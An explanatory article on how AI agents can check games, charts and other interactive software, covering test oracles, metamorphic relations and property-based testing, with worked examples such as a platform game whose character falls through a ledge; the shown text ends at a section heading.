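# How AI agents can check work whose correctness shows only when it is run, seen or played

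## The problem and the idea of a test oracle

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a code editor, a command line or a web browser. An agent can check much of the software it writes by running it on an input whose correct output is known and comparing that output with the text the program prints. Games, web pages, animations and music programs are harder to check because whether they are correct may show only when they run, appear on a screen, make a sound or respond to the person using them. Software engineers call any means of deciding whether an observed result is correct a *test oracle*, and they were struggling to find good ones long before agents began to write programs.

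Suppose somebody asks an agent for a small browser-based platform game in which a character walks along ledges, jumps between them and collects coins. The agent writes code that compiles and a set of tests that pass. It opens the page and takes a screenshot, which correctly shows a character standing on a green ledge under a blue sky. But when a person presses the jump key, the character goes up, then falls through the ledge and off the bottom of the screen.

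An ordinary mistake causes this bug. Many platform games let the character jump up through a ledge from underneath, so the code switches off collisions between the character and ledges when a jump begins, and should switch them back on when the character starts to fall. This game never switches them back on. One of the agent's tests confirms that the jump key gives the character upward speed. Another places the character in the air above a ledge and confirms that it lands. Both tests pass in the broken game, and no test checks whether the character can land after a jump.

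The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, controls its steps and decides when to accept its work; here it required only that the tests pass. The *builder* is the agent that produced the game. A *checker* is whatever examines the game and returns a verdict. It can be another agent, an ordinary program or, as here, the builder itself. *Modalities* are the forms that information about the game takes, such as text, image, sound or behaviour over time. The builder looked at text and one still image, but the fault was in the movement.

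The correctness of a program of this kind depends on at least four things: internal state, appearance, behaviour over time, and sound and feel. Internal state is the set of values the program holds while it runs, such as the character's height and speed, the score and the collision switch. Appearance can be wrong even when all those values are right. If the game draws a ledge thirty pixels to the left of where its physics puts it, the player can step onto the drawn ledge and fall. Faults in behaviour over time show only across a sequence, as when an enemy patrols correctly for a minute and then walks off into the air. Faults in sound and feel, such as a jump noise that comes half a second late or a jump that responds sluggishly to the key, don't show in a screenshot and perhaps not in any variable a tester would think to read. The fault in the example is in internal state and shows as behaviour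 over time. A single frame wouldn't reveal it, because a frame of the fall looks much like a frame of a normal jump.

### Reaching, observing and judging

To check the game, a checker must reach the state in which the fault matters, observe that state, and judge what it observes. Each step can fail separately. The builder's tests failed at the first step, because none of them put the character into the second half of a jump. A test that played a whole jump but read only the score would reach the fault and not observe it. A checker that watched a recording of the fall could still judge it wrongly, since many platform games let the player drop through a ledge on purpose by pressing down. To judge correctly, it would have to know that this game has no such move, or that nobody pressed the key.

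Research on testing breaks this down further. For a fault to make a test fail, execution must reach the faulty code; the fault must put the program into a wrong state (infection); the wrong state must spread to somewhere the test can access (propagation); and the test must check the part of the state that is wrong and reject it (revealability). *Ripples of a Mutation* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2024) shows how the last step can fail, using the example of a subscription account that holds 10 units of money. Charging for one month takes the 10 and marks the member as active. The faulty code then checks for "less than or equal to zero" instead of "less than zero", and marks the member as inactive again because the balance is now exactly zero. The test checks that the charge went through and that the account is empty, so it passes even though a paying customer has no membership. The collision switch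 in the platform game is the same kind of fault, a flag with the wrong value that no test reads.

Du and colleagues also measured how often this happens. They inserted 43,577 small artificial faults into ten open-source Java projects, analysed more than 1.1 million runs of the projects' own tests on the faulty versions, and compared the program's memory in each with that of a fault-free run. Executing the fault usually produced a wrong state (in 64 to 94 percent of runs, depending on the project), and a wrong state usually reached the test code (85 to 93 percent of the time), but the tests often failed to detect it. In dyn4j, a two-dimensional physics library and the project most like a platform game, the wrong state reached the test code in about 64 percent of runs, but only 47.7 percent of runs failed. In jline-reader, it reached the test code in about three quarters of runs, and fewer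 than a quarter failed. Deleting a call that returns no value, and so matters only through its side effects, was especially hard to catch. When the effects of the deletion reached the test code, only a quarter of runs failed.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because the study counted almost any difference in memory as a wrong state, even if a user would never care about it. They still suggest that a check can miss a fault when the evidence is already available, and that running more tests of the same sort would do little to help. For graphical interfaces, Xie and Memon (2007), in *Designing and comparing automated test oracles for GUI-based software applications*, had already found that the oracle significantly affects how well a test case detects faults and the resources it requires. They questioned the common belief that a test suite's power depends largely on the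 number and type of its test cases.

### When nobody knows the right answer

A program's output is easy to judge when the right answer is known. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Anyone who knows the calendar rule knows that the function must return "false" for 1900.

In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if an oracle is possible in theory but working out the correct output is too difficult in practice. Her plainest case is a program written to find out something nobody knows yet. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) quotes her remark that people who already had the result would have "no need to write such programs". A long scientific computation is one example. Weyuker also had in mind programs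 that produce more output than anybody can examine, which describes the platform game fairly well. At sixty frames a second, five minutes of play yields 18,000 pictures, and each one depends on which keys the player pressed and when. Nobody is going to write down the correct pictures in advance for even one sequence of key presses.

The survey by Barr and colleagues, which dates the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978, supplies the usual definitions. A *test activity* is either a stimulus, meaning anything that can change the program's observable behaviour, or a response, meaning anything an observer can find out about that behaviour. Both are broad. Key presses are stimuli, but so are the settings of the machine and the contents of a saved game. Responses include the picture on the screen and also memory contents, time taken and power consumed. A practical test is a sequence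 with at least one stimulus and at least one later observation. An oracle D is then a partial function from such sequences to a verdict:

D : sequences of test activities → {true, false}

*Partial* means that D may have no answer for some sequences. An oracle that covers only jumps returns nothing when the character walks. Returning nothing is different from returning "true", but a harness that reports "no failures found" treats the two alike. By this definition, the builder's screenshot check was thin because its only stimulus was loading the page.

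### Four classes of oracle, and the game under each

Barr and colleagues sort oracles by where their information comes from: a specification, some other artefact from which a tester can derive expectations, general knowledge that holds for nearly all programs, or a person. Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 in their survey, 317 dealt with specified oracles, more than with any other kind, and only 56 dealt with what to do when no automatic oracle exists.

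A *specified* oracle judges behaviour against a statement of what the program should do, such as that a character in the game who comes down on a ledge stands on it. Given a test that reaches the landing, this statement would catch the fault, but someone has to translate it before a program can apply it. They must decide how far the feet may sink into the ledge, for how many frames, and whether landing with half a foot over the edge counts. The survey lists this gap between an abstract statement and a concrete output among the difficulties of specified oracles, along with imprecise specifications and the lack of a formal one. A programmer can also put a fragment of specification straight into the code as an *assertion*, a condition that the program tests as it runs. For example, an assertion could require that the character never overlaps a ledge by more than five pixels while falling. The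 survey traces assertions back to Turing, who wanted the developer to write them and a separate tester to check them, whereas in the example the builder did both.

A *derived* oracle takes its expectations from documents, recorded executions or another version of the program. For the game, the obvious choice is its own previous version. If yesterday's version let the character land and today's does not, replaying the same key presses on both will expose the change. However, there is no earlier version on the first day, and the comparison misses any fault that was there from the start. A deliberate change, such as doubling the jump height, also makes every recorded path out of date. Barr and colleagues treat changed requirements separately from added features because a changed requirement means the new oracle has to contradict the old one on the same inputs, so a tester cannot simply add new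 expectations to the old set.

Other derived oracles don't need an earlier version. Davis and Weyuker proposed the *pseudo-oracle*, a second program, written independently by different people or in a different language, whose output should match the first program's. Metamorphic relations, which are rules about how outputs must be related when inputs change in a known way, also belong to this class. So do rules that a tool infers from runs of the program. Daikon, the best known of these tools, starts with a large stock of candidate rules and keeps those that no sample run violates. If the sample runs came from the broken game, such a tool could well infer that every jump ends below the bottom of the screen. A person then has to throw out the bad rules, but in an experiment the survey cites, people misclassified half of the incorrect rules that Daikon had inferred from a set of Java programs.

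An *implicit* oracle needs no knowledge of the particular program. Crashes, deadlocks and memory leaks are nearly always faults, whatever the software is for. Such oracles take little effort to use and catch a surprising share of failures in ordinary testing. In the projects that Du and colleagues studied, between 25 and 53 percent of the failing runs (leaving aside faults that merely altered a return value) showed an abnormal exit, such as an uncaught exception, from the faulty method itself. Many of these runs stopped before the test reached its own assertions. The falling character, however, causes no crash, because the physics code runs exactly as written while the character's position heads towards infinity. Implicit oracles are also not fully universal. Barr and colleagues note that behaviour abnormal in one system may be normal in another, and that even a crash can be the desired result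 in a system built to find crashes.

When no artefact can serve as the oracle, a person can, and this is called a *human* oracle. Someone who plays a broken game can tell within seconds that it is broken. A player can also settle questions that the other classes of oracle cannot, such as whether the jump feels good. The player's opinion is about as close to the truth on that question as anything gets, and the survey's definitions allow correctness to be a subjective human assessment. But human checking takes time and effort, and an agent that builds a game overnight has no player to ask. Some research reduces the effort by giving the person fewer and shorter cases to check. Other work makes each case easier to understand, which matters because machine-made inputs tend to be baffling. Ten minutes of random key presses may well break the game, but somebody then has to watch the recording and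 work out what should have happened.

### False passes and false alarms

An oracle can be wrong in two ways. A *false pass* is a verdict that faulty work is correct, and a *false alarm* is a verdict that correct work is faulty. Cem Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, calls them the miss and the false alarm, and concludes that oracles are heuristic devices: useful for making decisions, and sometimes misleading. Barr and colleagues put the same distinction formally. Let G be the *ground truth*, an imaginary oracle that has an answer for every sequence and always gives the right one. For any sequence a, an oracle D is

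- *sound* if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that whatever D accepts is in fact correct and there are no false passes;
- *complete* if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that D accepts everything that is in fact correct and there are no false alarms.

Soundness and completeness are each trivial to get alone. An oracle that rejects every game is sound, and one that accepts every game is complete. In general no oracle can be both, so testers must choose among partly correct ones. The builder's screenshot check is unsound because it accepted a broken game. A strict rule that the character's feet may never pass from above a ledge to below it would catch the fault, but it is incomplete if the design includes a deliberate drop.

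Checkers that use AI models add a complication, because the same model may return different verdicts on the same evidence. For this case, the survey defines a probabilistic oracle as sound if every sequence it accepts with a probability clearly above one half is in fact correct, and as complete if it accepts every correct sequence with such a probability. When both hold, repeating the check can raise confidence in the verdict to any desired level. A model that looks only at the opening screenshot and passes the broken game nine times in ten is unsound even in this relaxed sense, because it accepts faulty work with probability 0.9. Asking it a hundred times only makes the wrong verdict look firmer, since repetition reduces random error but can't make up for the model never having seen the jump.

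Whether a false alarm or a missed fault is worse depends on who has to deal with it. Molina, Gorla and d'Amorim (2025), in *Test Oracle Automation in the Era of LLMs*, regard false alarms as more critical, because a developer can still strengthen an oracle that misses faults, whereas false alarms lead to unnecessary debugging. As many as 47 percent of the assertions from TOGA, an earlier neural tool, raised false alarms. But their argument depends on a developer noticing the weak oracle and improving it. When an agent works alone and its harness accepts whatever passes, a false pass ends the task with the fault still in the work. False alarms also do damage there, because an agent may respond to one by changing code that was correct.

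Studies of oracles generated by language models report false passes more often than false failures. Of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, 38 report oracles too weak to catch the faults they should, and 11 report oracles so strict that they reject correct behaviour. These figures count the studies that mention each problem, which the reviewers warn may not match how often the problem happens. Only 13 of the 83 studies tested their oracles by injecting faults and seeing whether the oracles caught them. More often, researchers compared an oracle with one known to be good, but an oracle can closely resemble a good one and still miss the faults that matter. The real rate of false passes is therefore not well known.

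### What stands behind a verdict

A language model can write an oracle, for instance by turning a function's documentation into assertions, or it can act as the oracle and judge the output itself. Mughal and Bilal found that the model wrote an oracle for some other mechanism to apply in 65 of their 83 studies, and was itself the judge in 16. They argue that neither arrangement settles how far to trust the result. They distinguish three aspects of an oracle that the literature usually conflates. The *form* is its shape, such as an assertion or a metamorphic relation. The *mechanism* is how it produces a pass or fail, such as by executing the assertion or asking a model. The *source of authority* is what one would cite to defend the verdict. None of the fourteen earlier reviews they examined organises the field by source of authority.

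Six of their seven sources have counterparts in the survey by Barr and colleagues: a specification, the current code with its existing tests, a separate reference program, a previous version, general signs of failure such as crashes, and criteria that a person supplies. The seventh source, which is new, is the model's own knowledge, used without any outside document to support it.

If the builder wrote its tests by reading its own code, their expected results come from that code. The tests then check only that the program still behaves as it did when they were written, so they can catch a later change but not a fault that was already there.

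It also shows how little the phrase "a model judged it" conveys. That phrase names a mechanism. Of the 22 studies in the review that used a model as judge, nine rested mainly on the model's own knowledge, eight on a specification, three on criteria from a person, one on a previous version and one on the existing implementation. The same variety is available for the platform game, and a program can deliver the verdict as easily as a model can:

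| Authority behind the verdict | A program delivers it | A model delivers it |
|---|---|---|
| A written rule: a character that lands on a ledge stands on it | A script plays a jump and asserts that the feet stop at the ledge's height | A model reads the rule and watches a recording of a jump |
| The previous version of the game | A script replays the same keys on both versions and compares positions | A model compares recordings of the two versions |
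| Criteria from the person who wanted the game | A script times the delay between key press and jump against that person's limit | A model marks a recording against that person's list |
| The model's own knowledge of platform games | A script runs assertions that the model wrote from memory | A model looks at a screenshot and decides whether it seems right |

The bottom row needs the most attention. If a model writes assertions from memory, the script's verdict depends on what the model expects a platform game to do, just as the model's opinion of a screenshot does, even though the script looks much more objective. You may not be able to tell from the test file where an assertion came from, because one written from memory might be identical to one based on the written rule.

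Tests of interactive and visual software rely heavily on the model's own knowledge, the bottom row above. Of the 17 studies whose oracles rested mainly on that knowledge, seven concerned mobile apps, graphical interfaces or self-driving vehicles. Mughal and Bilal suggest this may be because such programs rarely come with a machine-executable specification. They call this kind of oracle the "least anchored option" because it can be wrong with no signal that it is, and they recommend pairing it with human review or independent cross-checks.

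They ordered the sources by reasoning about what a verdict can be based on, and did not measure error rates by source. They concede that a defective specification can be worth less than a well-tested reference program. Likewise, a capable model's own judgment might be a better basis for a verdict than a sloppy document.

The review counts a description of intended behaviour as a specification if people can inspect it, whoever wrote it. So if an agent building a game writes "landing on a ledge stops the fall" before it starts to code, and later checks the game against that sentence, it is testing against a specification. Writing the sentence down helps, because somebody can read it and object. But if the agent misunderstood what the person wanted, the sentence, the code and the test may all contain the same misunderstanding, and the game can then pass the test and still be wrong. The review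 recognises this weakness in a similar case, where one model writes several versions of a program and their majority output serves as the expected answer. It treats agreement among those versions as weaker evidence than agreement with a program that someone else developed independently.

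## Metamorphic testing: comparing runs when the right answer is unknown

A tester who doesn't know what a program should output for one input often knows how its outputs for two inputs should be related. Few people know the sine of 12 radians, but sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so a program that computes sines must return the same number for 12 and for π − 12. If it returns −0.5366 for 12 and −0.5291 for π − 12, at least one answer is wrong. Segura, Sánchez and colleagues use this example to introduce *metamorphic testing*, which checks a program by comparing related runs. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed it in a 1998 technical report, *Metamorphic Testing*, as a way to derive new test cases from existing ones.

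A *metamorphic relation* for a program P consists of a relation R between inputs and a relation R′ between outputs, such that for all inputs x₁ and x₂

R(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R′(P(x₁), P(x₂))

must hold if P is correct. In the sine example, R is the condition x₂ = π − x₁, and R′ is equality up to rounding error. Testers call x₁ the *source input* and x₂ the *follow-up input*. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MR-Coupler*, use a slightly wider definition in which R′ can also mention the inputs. That covers round trips, such as encrypting a message, decrypting the result and getting the original message back.

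R′ doesn't have to be equality, and a relation can involve more than two runs. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) give a search engine example in *Metamorphic Relation Generation*. If a user repeats a search but restricts it to one web domain, the results should be a subset of the original ones. Their matrix multiplication example, A×B + A×C = A×(B + C), needs three runs.

The procedure is short. Li and colleagues illustrate it with a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network whose links work in both directions:

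1. Choose a source input, here a network and two points a and b. Any input will do, since nobody has to know the answer.
2. Transform it into a follow-up input: the same network, but from b to a.
3. Run the program on both inputs.
4. Compare the outputs as R′ requires. Here the two paths must have the same length, though they need not be the same path.
5. Give a verdict. If the lengths differ, the program has failed. If they agree, it has passed for this pair of inputs, and both lengths may still be wrong.

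Once someone has thought of a metamorphic relation, it can serve as the oracle for any number of automatically generated tests, as Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable*.

### Graphics compilers

*Automated Testing of Graphics Shader Compilers* (Donaldson, Evrard and colleagues, 2017) provides the strongest evidence that metamorphic testing works for pictures. A *shader* is a small program that runs on a graphics chip, and the kind studied in the paper computes the colour of each pixel. A compiler in the chip's driver software translates the shader into machine code on the user's device. If the compiler makes a mistake, the picture may come out wrong, but there is no single correct image to compare it with. The shader language deliberately leaves rounding and the order of some operations open, so different chips can legitimately produce slightly different images.

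Their tool, GLFuzz, avoids the question by testing each compiler against itself. It takes an existing shader and rewrites it in ways that shouldn't affect what it computes, so that the original and the rewritten version must produce the same image. It has six kinds of rewriting. It can:

- insert code from another shader that never runs;
- insert jumps that never happen;
- insert code that does run but touches only its own variables;
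- replace an expression with an equivalent one, for instance by adding zero;
- pack several variables into one vector;
- wrap existing code in a loop that runs exactly once.

A good compiler would normally detect such padding and delete it, so GLFuzz makes many of the conditions depend on two numbers that the shader receives only when it runs. These numbers are always 0 and 1, but the compiler cannot determine that.

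GLFuzz compares the images' colour histograms, which record how much of each colour an image contains, because comparing pixel by pixel would flag harmless rounding differences. It flags a pair when the chi-squared distance between the histograms exceeds 100. It then undoes the rewriting bit by bit while the images still differ, until only a small change is left. In one case, a few lines of code that never run turned a scene in space completely white.

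Donaldson and colleagues took 100 shaders from a public website and generated 30,000 variants. They tested 17 combinations of graphics chip and driver, from all seven major designers (AMD, Apple, ARM, Imagination Technologies, Intel, NVIDIA and Qualcomm), and found faults in every one. Of the 71 issues they logged, 33 were wrong images, 20 were compilation errors, ten were security problems, one was a program that never finished, and seven turned out not to be bugs. The worst security problem let a malicious web page on a Samsung Galaxy S6 capture the contents of other browser tabs. Every designer confirmed and fixed at least one fault. *Putting Randomized Compiler Testing into Production*, a later paper by Donaldson, Evrard and Thomson, describes how they used the successor project at Google to add tests to the official conformance suite for Vulkan, a newer graphics standard.

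The relation was sound, but the comparison was often too strict. Three colleagues looked at 975 of the flagged pairs, and at least two of them judged the images identical in 407 cases, or 42 percent. The comparison can also miss faults, because the histogram doesn't record where the colours are. An object drawn in the wrong place could leave it almost unchanged. The study didn't measure how many faults the comparison missed. The rewriting also had a bug in its vector-packing step, which sometimes changed what a shader computed, and the researchers had to exclude variants that still contained it from part of their analysis. So even a correct relation can cause false alarms if the code that applies it is wrong.

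A failed comparison doesn't identify which run is at fault. On one ARM chip, the original shader produced a flat image, while the variant produced a three-dimensional scene much like the one other devices showed. The original image was wrong, and the pointless extra code in the variant had happened to stop the compiler from making its mistake.

### A chart and a mirrored level

An agent can use the same method on its own work. Suppose it has built a web page that draws a bar chart from a table, with the bars sorted alphabetically by label. The order of the rows shouldn't matter, so if the agent shuffles them and reloads the page, the chart should look the same. This test would catch a common mistake, where the code sorts the labels but leaves the values in their original order, so most bars get the wrong label. The relation holds only if the bars are meant to be sorted and no two rows share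 a label. If the chart were meant to follow the order of the table, almost every shuffle would cause a false alarm.

Another relation comes from multiplying every value by ten. The bars must keep their shapes and the numbers on the axis must grow tenfold, so a 0–50 axis becomes 0–500. Ten is a good choice because charting software usually ends an axis at a round number, and a round number times ten is still round. Multiplying by three might turn a 0–50 axis into a 0–200 one, which would shrink the bars even though the chart was correct. The agent should measure each bar as a fraction of the plot's height, since the longer axis numbers may leave less room for the plot.

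Data visualisation researchers had already arrived at similar rules. *An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design* (Kindlmann and Scheidegger, 2014) sets out three principles for charts. Two of them are that arbitrary choices in how the data are stored, such as row order, shouldn't alter the chart, and that meaningful changes in the data should be visible in the chart. *Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (McNutt and colleagues, 2020) found that metamorphic testing could reliably identify many types of misleading chart with relatively little prior knowledge of the data.

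The agent can test the platform game without calculating where the character should end up, by building a mirror image of a level and swapping the left and right keys. If the level is W pixels wide and the character's centre ends at horizontal position x in the original run, it must end at W − x in the mirrored run, at the same height. This catches collision code that checks only one side of the character, or a character that runs faster to the left than to the right.

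The relation fails even in a correct game if the two runs use different random numbers, or if the enemies keep to a fixed direction instead of being mirrored too. Many games also store a character's position as that of its left edge. The mirrored position is then W − w − x, where w is the character's width, and a checker that omits w will report a fault in every run.

### How faulty programs pass

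Suppose the chart page crashes on loading and shows nothing. Shuffling the rows gives two identical blank pages, so the relation holds even though the page is broken. Every relation that requires two pictures to be the same has this weakness, because a program that always produces the same output satisfies any R′ that holds between a thing and itself. The mirrored level has a similar weakness. If the game doesn't respond to the keyboard, the character stays at its starting point in both versions, and the relation holds because the two starting points are mirror images.

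A relation that requires a difference catches these failures. Doubling one non-zero value must change the chart, and a blank page doesn't change. In the game, a run with the right key held down in open space must end further right than a run with no keys pressed. Relations of this kind aren't enough alone either, since a page of random noise changes every time. The table shows how three chart relations deal with a blank page, a page of noise, and a chart that draws every bar a tenth too short:

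| Relation | Blank page | Random noise | Every bar a tenth too short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the rows: the picture stays the same | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Multiply all values by ten: the bars stay the same and the axis numbers grow tenfold | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Double one value: the picture changes | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The blank page fails the tenfold relation only if the checker requires an axis to be present. A script that just checks that each axis number has grown tenfold will pass a blank page, because there are no numbers to check.

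The last column of the table is the harder problem, because an error that affects both runs in the same way cancels out when they are compared. In the original platform game, the character falls through a ledge after jumping. Mirroring the level doesn't reveal this fault, because the character falls through the ledge in both versions and ends up in mirrored positions. A better relation compares a run in which the character stands still on a ledge for two seconds with one in which it jumps straight up once and waits until the two seconds are over. The character should finish at the same height in both runs, but in the broken game it ends the second run far below the ledge. The agent doesn't need to know the strength of gravity or the height of the jump, but it should pick a ledge that doesn't crumble and has no other ledge within reach above it.

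Adding relations narrows the range of errors that can escape, but may never close it. Donaldson and colleagues point out that a program that returns 0 for every input satisfies both sin(−x) = −sin(x) and sin(x + 2π) = sin(x). It also satisfies sin(x) = sin(π − x), as does a program that returns twice the correct sine. Both fail if the tester adds the relation

sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1,

since the left side comes to 0 for the constant program and to 4 for the doubled one. But a program that returns −sin(x) passes all four relations and is wrong nearly everywhere. One known value exposes it, because the sine of π/2 is 1 and the program returns −1. The short bars in the chart are similar. If somebody checks that a bar for the value 40 reaches the 40 mark on the axis, the error is obvious.

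Satisfying a metamorphic relation is therefore necessary for correctness but not sufficient. In the terms used earlier for oracles, a valid relation with an accurate comparison is complete, because it never rejects correct work, but generally unsound, because it can accept faulty work.

### Relations proposed by language models

Metamorphic testing assumes that the relation between runs is valid. A tester can prove this for sines, but nobody can for most software. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) calls the source of relations the method's "perennial weakness", since people guess them, mine them from existing material or crowd-source them. It treats mathematical optimisation as a rare exception, because theory there supplies proven relations. An agent building a chart or a game will have to come up with its own relations.

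Language models are good at proposing candidate relations. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies on metamorphic testing and language models, some of which ask models to propose relations. Luu and colleagues asked ChatGPT for relations for nine systems. Some were correct, including some for systems that nobody had tested this way before, but many were vague, unjustifiable or wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tried on 37 systems, produced valid relations that human testers had overlooked and a good number that sounded plausible but were wrong. A more structured method, with self-checking and expert feedback, did better on a program for thermal-hydraulic safety design, recovering all 44 relations that experts had identified and finding 24 more.

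Zheng and colleagues conclude that models may shift the bottleneck from thinking up relations to finding out which ones are valid (a "validity bottleneck"). Terragni also lists the automatic discovery of relations as an open problem.

Two recent studies measured how often metamorphic relations are invalid. In *Assessing Behavioral Validation in UI Component Test Suites Using Inferred Metamorphic Relations*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models infer relations for 214 interface components, such as menus and input fields, from four widely used libraries. Two of the researchers examined a sample of 420 relations and judged 88.6 percent usable, 6.4 percent invalid or unsupported, and 5.0 percent duplicates. The process had already filtered out relations that relied on undocumented or unobservable behaviour, so the models' raw output was probably worse.

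Xu and colleagues measured how often runnable metamorphic tests failed on Java code presumed to be correct, which is closer to what an agent would experience. Depending on the model, 10.8 to 20.7 percent of the tests failed with plain prompting, compared with 5.5 to 14.2 percent with their own method. The strongest model in the study had the lowest failure rate with both methods, so newer models may well do better.

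Relations that look right on paper can still fail when they are run. Pei and colleagues added an assertion for each of 200 relations that the libraries' existing tests exercised but didn't check, and 119 of the assertions failed. They traced 84 of those failures to a mismatch between the component and the assertion, but they don't count these as defects because a mismatch doesn't show which of the two is wrong. Poor assertions probably explain many of the 84, since the libraries are mature and widely used, and some of the assertions came from a default template.

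Even a valid relation can produce false alarms when outputs are hard to compare. Terragni's group collected 191 published relations for language tasks, implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models. When they examined 937 of the reported violations by hand, only about 62 percent were real. Many of the false alarms came from language itself, for example when a paraphrase slightly changed the meaning of a sentence. Terragni expects fewer false alarms for code, which is easier to check automatically.

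Even so, relations from models could help most with behavior that developers rarely test. The libraries' own tests explicitly checked fewer than half of the relations that Pei and colleagues inferred, including only 17.4 percent of those about content overflowing its box and 18.8 percent of those about the consistency of animations. Even where the existing tests already checked a relation, they caught only 48 of the 80 faults that the researchers had planted to break such relations.

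To weed out invalid relations, Xu and colleagues run each generated test, with about ten extra inputs, on the original program and on a copy with an artificial fault. They keep the test if it passes more often on the original, or if it always passes on both. Tests produced by the full method exposed 44 percent of 50 real bugs. But the filter relies on the original program being mostly right, which an agent can't assume about a game it has just written. In the broken platform game, the comparison between standing still and jumping fails every time. It therefore can't pass more often on the original than on a faulty copy, so the filter would discard the one relation that reveals the bug. Zheng and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, checking each candidate relation against a specification. This avoids the problem because it doesn't treat the program's current behaviour as evidence of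 what is correct.

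## Property-based testing: stating what must always hold

A *property* is a statement, such as "the output is sorted" or "the player is never inside a wall", that must hold for every allowed input or sequence of actions. A single run can reveal a violation of a property like these, whereas checking a metamorphic relation takes at least two. In *property-based testing*, a person or an agent states the property, and a program tries hundreds of random inputs to find one that breaks it.

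*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced the method as a library of about 300 lines for the programming language Haskell. One example tests a function that reverses a list. If a list xs is followed by a list ys, reversing the combined list must give the reverse of ys followed by the reverse of xs. QuickCheck tries this on 100 random pairs of lists and either reports that all passed or prints a pair that failed. If the tester mistakenly writes the rule with the reverse of xs first, a pair like [2] and [−2, 1] exposes the error.

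For a program f with a set of possible inputs X, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the claim under test as

for all x in X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

Here pre(x) means that x is an input the program is supposed to handle, and P is the property. Since X is usually too large to test in full, a pass is only evidence that the claim holds. The property may also be too weak. If P requires only that the output is sorted, a sorting function that loses half its input can still pass, so the tester also has to require that the output contains the same elements as the input.

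### Generators and shrinking

The *generator* produces the random inputs, and a bad generator can make a test nearly worthless without warning. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into a sorted list by drawing random lists and discarding the unsorted ones. All 100 tests passed, but only 19 used lists with more than one element, because short lists are much more likely to be sorted by chance. When they tested a program that matches logical terms, over 95 percent of the cases that counted were trivial. They reduced this to 20–25 percent by writing a generator that builds pairs likely to match. They warn of a "false sense of security" when a program passes many easy tests.

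About a third of the errors they found were in the program. The rest were in the test, split roughly evenly between the generator and the property. Even a wrong property can reveal that somebody misunderstood the program.

*Shrinking* turns a failing input into a smaller one that still fails. Claessen and Hughes credit it to a user, Andy Gill, who extended the original QuickCheck to do this. Well-Typed (2023), a Haskell consultancy, illustrates the need for it with the false claim that x − y always equals y − x. A random test might refute the claim with 38 and 23, which leaves the reader wondering what is special about those numbers. The pair 0 and 1 also refutes it and is easier to understand. Hypothesis, the main property-based testing library for Python, shrinks inputs indirectly, by simplifying the sequence of random choices that produced the failing input and running the generator again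 on the simpler sequence. MacIver and Donaldson describe this method in *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation*.

### Random sequences of actions

Interactive programs need *stateful* testing, in which the random input is a sequence of actions. Such sequences are harder to generate and shrink, because later actions can depend on earlier ones. For example, a test must create a database table before it can add rows to it (Well-Typed, 2019).

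Suppose an agent has built a small text editor with keys for letters, Backspace, Left, Right and undo. After any sequence of keys, undoing every edit must restore the starting text. The agent can state this property with very little knowledge of the editor. Suppose also that the editor undoes a Backspace incorrectly, putting the deleted letter back at the cursor's current position instead of where the letter came from. It undoes a typed letter correctly, removing the character at the position where the letter went in and leaving the cursor there.

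The text starts as "ab" with the cursor at the end. A random sequence of twelve actions breaks the property, and the shrinker then drops groups of actions, keeping any shorter sequence that still fails:

| Actions | Text after undoing every edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| c, d, Left, Backspace, Left, e, Right, Backspace, Left, Right, f, Left | ac | Fails |
| c, d, Left, Backspace, Left, e | ac | Fails |
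| Backspace, Left, e | ba | Fails |
| Backspace, Left | ba | Fails |
| Left | ab | Passes |
| Backspace | ab | Passes |

The shrinker stops at Backspace, Left. MacIver (2019) calls such a sequence "one-minimal", meaning that removing any single action makes the failure disappear. A developer or the agent can now see that the fault involves deleting a letter and then moving the cursor, which was hard to see in the original twelve actions.

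An editor that ignored every key would also satisfy the undo property. To catch that, the test can keep a simple *model* of the editor and compare the two after each action. The model could be a string, a cursor position and a full copy of the text from before each edit, so that undo restores the last copy. Copying the whole text for each edit would be wasteful in a real editor, but it keeps the model simple enough to trust.

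For the platform game, the actions are keys held down for some number of frames. The property can be that the character's rectangle never overlaps a solid tile. This is an *invariant*, a condition that must hold in every state, and checking it requires no model. Suppose the character can slide under a low block, and the code doesn't check for room above before returning it to full height when the player releases the key. The testing tool might find a run of several hundred key presses that ends with the character's head inside a block, then shrink it to two actions, "slide under the block" and "release".

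### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a randomly generated sequence has probability q of triggering a fault. One run misses the fault with probability 1 − q, and n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one run finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n

If one sequence in a thousand triggers the fault (q = 0.001), 1,000 runs have about a 63 percent chance of finding it, and 3,000 runs have about a 95 percent chance. For any small q, about 3/q runs give a 95 percent chance.

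This assumes that the runs are independent, that q is the same in each, and that the property fails whenever the fault occurs. Independence is easy to lose. If a harness reuses the same random seed, for example, 3,000 runs may amount to one run repeated 3,000 times. A saved game or browser data left over from one run can also affect the next.

The value of q depends on the generator as well as the program. If a fault needs five particular keys in order and the generator picks among eight keys at random, a five-key sequence triggers it once in 32,768 tries on average, so a 95 percent chance of finding it takes about 98,000 runs. Longer sequences are more likely to contain those five keys in order. If the generator never holds two keys at once, a fault that requires two held keys has q = 0, and no number of runs will find it.

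### Properties over time

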